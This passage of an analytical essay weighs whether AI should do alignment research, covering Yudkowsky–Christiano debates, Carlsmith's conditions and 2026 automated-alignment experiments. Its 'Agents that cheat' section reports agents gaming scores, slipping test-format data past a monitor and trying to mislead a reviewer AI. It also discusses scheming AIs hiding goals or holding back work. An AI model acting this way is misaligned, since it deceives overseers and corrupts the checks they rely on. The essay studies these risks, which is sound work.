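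It also ranks tasks only by their danger, not by how much each would achieve. A correct solution to alignment would be worth more than an engineering feat that gives people time to look for one. With invented figures, suppose a project's AGI has a 30% chance of completing the engineering without disaster and a 10% chance of safely producing a correct solution to alignment. If the extra time gives people a 50% chance of solving alignment, the engineering plan succeeds 15% of the time and is the better choice. At 20%, it succeeds only 6% of the time and is the worse one.

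The case for engineering therefore depends on confidence in human researchers, and Yudkowsky's was falling. In a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, he wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard" (recalled in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). His hope that people would first enhance their own intelligence makes more sense given this pessimism, because enhancement would make them more likely to use the extra time well.

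### How much alignment does the engineering already need?

An AGI that can build molecular machinery has to understand its instructions, stop when it has finished, and let its operators correct it. If engineers could make an AGI trustworthy enough for this, it's fair to ask why they couldn't also trust it with alignment research.

Alignment research may have looked like a worse task than engineering because the AGI's safety would come partly from what it doesn't think about. The behaviorist genie was meant to be safer because it was banned from modelling minds, but according to Arbital, that ban would also block obvious routes to progress on building AGI. If its makers lifted the ban so that it could do alignment research, they would be relying entirely on its goals to keep it safe.

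Christiano's objection to the genie can also be raised against this answer. He argued that an AI which becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people must have something deeply wrong with it. If he was right, its makers shouldn't trust it with nanotechnology either. Yudkowsky's ranking makes a practical difference only if there is a range of AIs whose goals are good enough for restricted engineering but not for unrestricted research. Such a range is plausible, since restrictions give a small flaw fewer ways to do harm. Nobody knows how wide it is, or whether a project could tell that its AI was in it.

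### Did MIRI make this argument in 2015–2017?

MIRI's writing from those years only implies that alignment research was a worse task than engineering. In the unfinished Arbital dialogue, Bob worries about a machine that does alignment research, but nobody develops his worry into a comparison of tasks. The page on the behaviorist genie mentions the loss of alignment research as a drawback of the restriction and does not present such research as a danger to avoid.

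In the 2016 question session, Jessica Taylor said that much of MIRI's new research programme on machine learning dealt with task-directed AGI, "which can be limited (e.g. not self-improving)". Bensinger wrote in the same session that the first AGIs should probably have much more limited abilities and more modest goals than a system that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Taylor also said her team designed the programme by asking what they would study if AGI were about 20 years away and resembled the machine learning of the day. They chose research for people to do, and she did not argue for or against handing it to an AI.

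Taylor wrote two posts at the start of 2017 in which the argument would have fitted naturally. One outlined why MIRI and Christiano were pursuing different research, and the other, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), set out the key motivations for MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design". MIRI's main worry, as she described it, was that a powerful AI might come to contain reasoning that its designers didn't understand, directed at goals they hadn't chosen. People could avoid this by doing the high-level planning themselves and using limited AIs as tools. Her main concern about that approach was that it might take a great deal of human labour and still be less effective than a more capable AI. She also found it at least somewhat compelling that, as Christiano suggested, AI systems could help people oversee other AI systems.

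The pieces of the argument were in place by October 2017, when Yudkowsky last edited the page on the minimality principle. Someone who applied that principle to alignment research in 2017 would probably have reached the conclusion he gave Ngo in 2021. But attributing the full argument to MIRI in 2015 means inferring it from these pieces, though an explicit version may exist in a talk or a private discussion.

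### The 2018 critique of amplification

Yudkowsky came closer to an explicit argument in 2018, when he criticised Christiano's proposal for "capability amplification". Christiano wanted to start with fairly weak AIs that are safe, and have many copies work together on problems that none of them could solve alone. Developers would then train a new AI to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process with copies of the new AI. If the AI stayed safe through every round, the result would be a very capable AI that people could trust.

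Yudkowsky doubted that the safety of the members would carry over to the group. In the version he and Christiano had discussed, each member works for at most a day and passes messages to others, and none of them sees all of the work. He imagined members who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. The group has to invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. If it succeeds, no member understands how. Even members with good intentions can't tell whether the invention will serve a good or bad purpose.

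This objection to one way of having AIs do AI research connects the difficulty of checking to the research itself. People trust a colleague's work partly because the colleague understands it and means well. In Yudkowsky's picture, the members mean well but do not understand the work; only the group understands it, and nobody has established the group's intentions.

Christiano replied that a group of AIs becomes misaligned only through particular kinds of harmful optimization. He wanted to start with AIs that weren't doing any of it, combine them without introducing it, and continue from there. He agreed that the plan works only if this is possible, and suggested finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment.

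Yudkowsky's other main objection concerned AIs that imitate people. He thought that an AI able to imitate a person exactly would avoid many of the usual dangers, because its work would have only the properties of the person's own work. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could imitate even a person of below-average intelligence thinking for a day would already be a very powerful AGI. Its makers would need some way to trust it before they could use it to build something trustworthy. He asked why, if they had such a method, they wouldn't use it to align a powerful AGI directly.

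He also estimated what it would cost to do without trust. Christiano had once mentioned training a million different predictors and comparing their predictions with what real people do. Yudkowsky considered a dishonest predictor that gives harmful messages a one-in-a-million chance of replacing the genuine ones. Each time the makers consult a real person and get a genuine message, the odds that this predictor is the honest one fall only slightly, to 0.999999 of what they were. After *n* checks they have fallen to

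0.999999ⁿ

of their starting value. This is about 37% after a million checks, and it drops below one in 1,000 only after about seven million. If each check takes one person a day of thought, seven million checks take more than 19,000 years of human thinking. Yudkowsky doubled the number of checks to allow for predictors that would survive by luck. If the AI attacked a billion messages in this way, it would still corrupt about a thousand of them.

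Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce the number of checks to a small, fixed number for each bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about that method for other reasons. He agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation, and he placed more hope in having a smarter overseer check each AI's work, with some insight into how the AI had reached its answer. He wrote that if someone convinced him this kind of oversight was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

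The progress of language models has weakened one part of the critique. They have learned to imitate human writing far better than Yudkowsky's remarks would have led most readers to expect, without first becoming superintelligent. But they don't imitate people exactly, and he thought the guarantee of safety might disappear quickly as the imitation became less exact. An AI that merely seems human to a human judge could still have any bad property the judge can't detect.

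Yudkowsky's critique objected that Christiano's plan seemed to need an aligned superintelligence before it could produce one. He still called the idea behind the plan a genuinely different approach, and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. The critique doesn't compare alignment research with engineering.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. According to *Resources for Chapter 11* on the book's website, that chapter answers the question "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" By then the idea had become a company strategy, which *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also on the website, traces to OpenAI's former "superalignment" team. One of the people behind that team moved to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which, in Yudkowsky and Soares's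 view, now treats having AIs "somehow solve the problem" as a central part of its plan.

They add a secondary argument to the one in the chapter, that people simply can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. This claim resembles Ngo's 2021 guess about why human judgement makes science more dangerous than theorem-proving, but it is stronger, and seems too strong as a general statement. People can check a proof, or measure whether a new training method makes a known fault less common. They are much less able to tell whether a complete plan would work on an AI more capable than any they have tested, and a company that wants AI to solve the whole problem would have to make that judgement.

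Yudkowsky and Soares also write that solving alignment seems to take a lot of skill. If it does, an AI no better than today's researchers would probably produce more proposals for them to disagree about. A much better AI might find the answer, but people would have to decide whether to believe it before they knew how to make such an AI trustworthy.

An AI could also help by being faster than people without being smarter. A human-level AI running at the speed of Arbital's fifty uploads would gain as much time as they would. But unlike the uploads, it would not have started out as a particular person whose values colleagues already had reason to trust.

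## The case for letting AI do alignment research, and the evidence so far

The case against having an AGI do alignment research rests on several claims, and critics of that case dispute different ones. Richard Ngo doubted that an AI able to do the research must be close to taking over. Paul Christiano disputed the claims that people can't check the research and that somebody first has to end the danger with a single act. Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith accepted much of the danger but argued that the AI only needs to be about as good as a human expert. Several experiments from 2026 bear on these disputes.

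### Knowing a lot and wanting little

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo started from the differences between training an AI and evolving a human. Our ancestors had to survive in the physical world, and gaining power over the tribe often helped them. A system that learns mainly by predicting text gets no such training. Ngo thought it plausible that such a system could understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. People could then use it to help solve alignment before anyone built an AI that would decide to take over.

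He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do several reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. He would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had first needed to train language models on tasks in complex simulated environments.

Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what an ability consists of will imagine it as more separate from other abilities than it is. He said mathematicians reuse reasoning that their ancestors needed for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people. Even a proof involves goals, since the mathematician has to establish smaller results on the way to the main one. Ngo thought there was an opposite bias too, because people who don't know how abilities work may lump separate ones together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see can also hear.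 We can't determine from these biases how separate the abilities needed for research and takeover are, so we need evidence about actual systems.

The evidence since then is mixed. Language models became useful for research before any of them could take over the world, as Ngo expected. But developers have also trained them by trial and error to carry out long tasks, because an AI that only answers questions is less useful. Ngo had suggested that an agent might forget what it was doing after a week if nobody trained it to have a long-term memory. In one of the 2026 experiments, agents worked on a problem for up to two days, starting each attempt in a fresh session and reading their own notes from a file. The file replaced the missing memory, so the lack of an ability like this gives little protection once somebody wants to work around it.

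Ngo's argument also depends on AIs staying at a useful but safe level long enough for people to benefit from their help. Yudkowsky mostly expected that phase to last less than five years, after which anyone could make an AGI deadly by running it on more computers.

### Help before danger

Christiano was more optimistic about that phase. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that AIs will improve themselves much as people improve AI now, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. An AI could make small contributions of each kind well before it could double the pace of AI research, so there would be no sudden point at which it became "smart enough to improve itself" and quickly surpassed everyone else. By the time it could double that pace, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

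He also thought an AI would have trouble hiding its ability until it was strong enough to attack. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and this training selects against any AI that underperforms. So before anyone has an AI that can design molecular machinery, they will have had one that did something slightly less impressive.

If Christiano was right, a project doesn't have to choose between engineering and alignment research, because no single act has to end the danger. He expected aligned AIs to reduce it gradually by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating what unaligned AI can do, and using up opportunities for rapid growth that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit. He thought the search for a pivotal act led to unrealistic plans. A laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments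 would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

Christiano also disputed the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's alignment research. He wrote that checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A programmer may need a week to find the cause of a bug but only a minute to confirm that the fix works. Leike made the same argument about alignment research in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours.

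Checking a plan can be much easier than producing one and still not be reliable enough. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 plans for aligning a more powerful system, and only one would work. If a reviewer almost always recognises a working plan and wrongly accepts just 1% of the others, she will accept about 11 plans, 10 of which would fail. In most fields she could try all 11 and keep the one that worked, but she can't do this if trying a bad plan means losing control of a powerful AI.

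People have also struggled to settle alignment disagreements among themselves. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about whether he or Christiano was right. An AI that might be lying, and might not think like a human, would be harder to judge than these two honest men.

Christiano conceded that faster research would not be enough by itself, because AIs may also fail to solve a problem that people can't solve. He also accepted that AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. His argument gives a reason to expect useful help before the most dangerous systems arrive. That help may or may not be enough, depending on how hard alignment is, which he thought nobody knew.

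### Leike's minimum and MIRI's

In 2022 Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that customers can use. People would build an AI aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, use it to align a more capable AI, and continue from there. They would not need a method that works for a superintelligence before they started.

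The first AI in this series would not have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and in many copies. It would not need access to the open internet. It also would not have to tell people everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful.

"Minimal" in MIRI's "minimal aligned AGI" referred to the AGI's abilities, not its alignment, and people would do the alignment research. Leike wanted AI to do that research and would accept an AI aligned only enough for the job. His plan is closer to the "minimally aligned" AGI that some readers mistakenly thought MIRI was recommending.

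In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith gives a simple argument for aiming at Leike's target first. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely, so building an AI that can safely do this research is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it may be much easier. If people can build an aligned superintelligence without AI help, they can also build a safe AI alignment researcher.

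The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how much easier the first target is. A sceptic can reply that nearly all the difficulty lies in making an AI trustworthy once it is as capable as a top researcher, so the plan requires most of the solution before the AI can help. Carlsmith doubted this because he expected superintelligence to bring many problems of its own. Leike acknowledged a different drawback. Most of the daily work in experimental alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that speeds up the first could speed up the second at least as much.

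Carlsmith also objected to the joke that people want AI to do their "alignment homework". He noted that nobody makes the same complaint about cancer research, and that people already expect AI to take over much of the work of building stronger AI.

### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, thought there was "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Doing so would take good ways to evaluate the research, protection against AIs that secretly work against their makers, and enough time, data, staff and computing power.

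He sorted research by how people can check it. Some work can be judged by whether a number goes up, as when a developer measures how well a model predicts text. Experimental science is less clear-cut, but new experiments can expose a wrong idea, and people have a good record of judging it. He called the rest "conceptual research". Before people have to rely on such work, they can assess it only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy and forecasting, which people have a much weaker record of judging.

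Alignment research includes both experimental and conceptual work. Testing whether a training method makes a model lie less often is close to improving a score on a benchmark. Working out what a model's good behaviour implies about a far more capable successor is largely conceptual. Carlsmith proposed automating the experimental work first, then using a great deal of it to find better ways to check the conceptual work.

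In his example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, would then try to obtain the right results with the AI's help. They might have two AIs argue for opposite answers or break the question into smaller ones. String theorists already know the results, so they could check whether the method worked. A method that passed many such tests would deserve some trust on questions without known answers.

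The test is less informative if the AI wants to mislead people. A code review that catches innocent mistakes may miss faults that a programmer has hidden on purpose. An AI with hidden goals could also hold back its best ideas, and no review of its finished work would reveal this. Carlsmith hoped that the first AIs able to do top-level research would not have such goals, or that developers could detect and correct the ones that did. He also considered getting useful research from scheming AIs by accepting only work that people could check very thoroughly. He thought this should scare us, and that people should look for another plan before resorting to it.

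Carlsmith agreed that alignment research makes an AI think about dangerous subjects more than a narrow science does, and that this is a reason to use AI for narrow science instead. But he thought most of the narrower plans would require the world to hold back AI development for a long time, which he didn't want to rely on. The training data of current models also already covers psychology, game theory and computer security. Using these models for alignment research makes them engage with those subjects more, but he judged the extra risk worth taking.

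This is a reasonable answer for anyone who plans to use a language model, but it would not persuade someone who still hoped to build a behaviorist genie, because that person objects to the training data itself. Yudkowsky's preferred alternative was to have an AI that understands biology look for ways to make adults more intelligent, though he added that people who tried this would probably die.

### Mistakes that nobody intends

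A later critique comes from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) accepts the defenders' most important assumption, that the AI isn't scheming, but argues that honest AIs doing alignment research could still convince people that a dangerous AI is safe.

They consider a plan much like Leike's. Each generation of AI helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next one, an estimate of the probability that the new AI is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new AI. The plan fails if an assessment is convincing but wrong.

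Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen because much of the work has no clear standard of success and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. Developers can't let an AI risk causing a catastrophe just to see what it does. They have to test other things, such as whether it tells the truth in an experiment, and judge from the results how it would behave when the stakes are high.

They also have to combine many results. Suppose a laboratory runs five tests, each with a 10% chance of passing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 2% chance that the tests share a blind spot, for example because the same AI designed them all, the chance that all five pass it is about 2%. That is 2,000 times higher, even though each test on its own still has a 10% chance of passing it.

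Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, and human reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for.

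Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself, as physicists did when they gave up the ether. But physicists had decades to correct their mistake, while a laboratory that deploys a dangerous AI may not get another chance. This is a good reply to the claim that checking research is easier than producing it, because in most fields checking includes finding out later what went wrong. It doesn't rule out Carlsmith's plan, since his string-theory experiment is a way to find out beforehand how well people check research. Bowkis and colleagues see two leading candidates for a solution, predicting how AIs generalise from easy tasks to hard ones and using AI to improve human oversight, but they argue that neither is ready.

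### Giving AI researchers a score

The 2026 experiments tested AI on alignment problems that researchers had quantified. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces faults in language models with little human help, including political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced a more ambitious experiment in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AIs smarter than themselves.

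The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that a training method recovers, according to Claw Times, a secondary source. If the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong student would reach 80% with perfect teaching, a method that gets the student to 70% recovers half the gap. Anthropic's human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000, according to an outside summary also titled *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*.

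This is a striking result on an important alignment question, but the experimenters could calculate the score only because they already had the right answers. A company trying to supervise an AI smarter than its staff would not have those answers, so it couldn't tell a method that recovered 97% of the gap from one that recovered 23%.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, power seeking, making up facts and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They tried to improve small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

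For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions for training.

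The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. A method that makes no improvement on one of the tests scores zero overall, so an agent can't do well by training the model for a single test.

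The agents improved the models on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all cases, the improvement also appeared in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents new situations to provoke the fault. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behaved and did not merely learn to pass particular tests.

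The evidence that the models kept their other abilities is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods may therefore have improved safety partly by making the models less useful.

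### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year, had published on one of the faults, and had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea.

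Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues treats this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing their scores. This was a large disadvantage because the scores were combined with a geometric mean, so a method that worked well on two tests but slightly worsened a third scored zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, and because test scores vary by chance, the highest will usually be somewhat too high.

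On deception, the size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends on which methods are compared. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers closed 20%. However, the agents' average counts only the best method from each of several runs, and the human average includes every proposal. When Anthropic compared the agents' best method with the best human one, the agents' method did only 20% better.

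Chen and colleagues then gave the agents in 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. This doesn't show that human research was useless, because both groups began by reading the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed a single published technique. The agents were very good at adapting and tuning methods that people had already invented. Anthropic suggests that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

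### A weaker model trains a stronger one

One experiment came close to the first step of Leike's plan. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit. Anthropic's full training for the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

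The result is less impressive than it looks. In the main study Petri was an independent check, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, and a method chosen for its score on an audit tends to look better on that audit than elsewhere. The stronger model was also only two points ahead on an index, 158 to 156, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can align one much stronger than itself.

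The experiment does support part of Yudkowsky's case, because Sonnet 5 chose training data that changed the character of a stronger AI, which is close to the ability he feared. People controlled the computers and the scoring, and Sonnet 5 had no evident goal of misusing its position. But an AI with bad goals could use the same skill to pass them on.

### Agents that cheat

Some agents tried to break the rules. After the main study, Chen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, an agent made training data that copied the format of a test and tried to get it past the monitor. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. One agent planned to include a forbidden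 kind of example and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

The agents in these cases behaved as if they wanted a better score, which isn't evidence that they wanted power. A few of them looked for wording that would persuade a reviewer, a mild version of the manipulation that the behaviorist genie was meant to be unable to attempt. The monitor could catch this because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it found most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models.

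### Beyond the measurable problems

The agents in these studies are nearly the opposite of a behaviorist genie. They are built on language models trained on an enormous amount of text about people, they write code, and their job is to change the behaviour of other AIs. By the minimality principle, both the agents and their task are the wrong kind. The agents nevertheless did useful alignment work without causing a catastrophe, as Ngo and Christiano expected of AIs at this level. Yudkowsky's concession about a "village idiot" AGI was narrower, covering only one trained on subjects like mathematics.

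The experiments provide little evidence about research that has no score. Chen and colleagues write that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also regard their tests as only stand-ins for how a model behaves in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents made numbers go up after people had done the conceptual work of deciding which numbers mattered.

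The gap between scored and unscored research could matter more as AIs improve. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The team's agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train. If every attempt required days of observation, the same search would take years on the same equipment, while work on making AI more capable could continue with faster feedback.

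More experiments could narrow the disagreement. Carlsmith's test with withheld string-theory results would be informative, and a laboratory could try something like it now. But such tests may not settle the matter before a mistake becomes fatal, as Yudkowsky feared in his exchange with Christiano on Arbital. The people who run the agents of 2026 can still check, stop and retrain them, so the agents' successes come from a time before mistakes become fatal.
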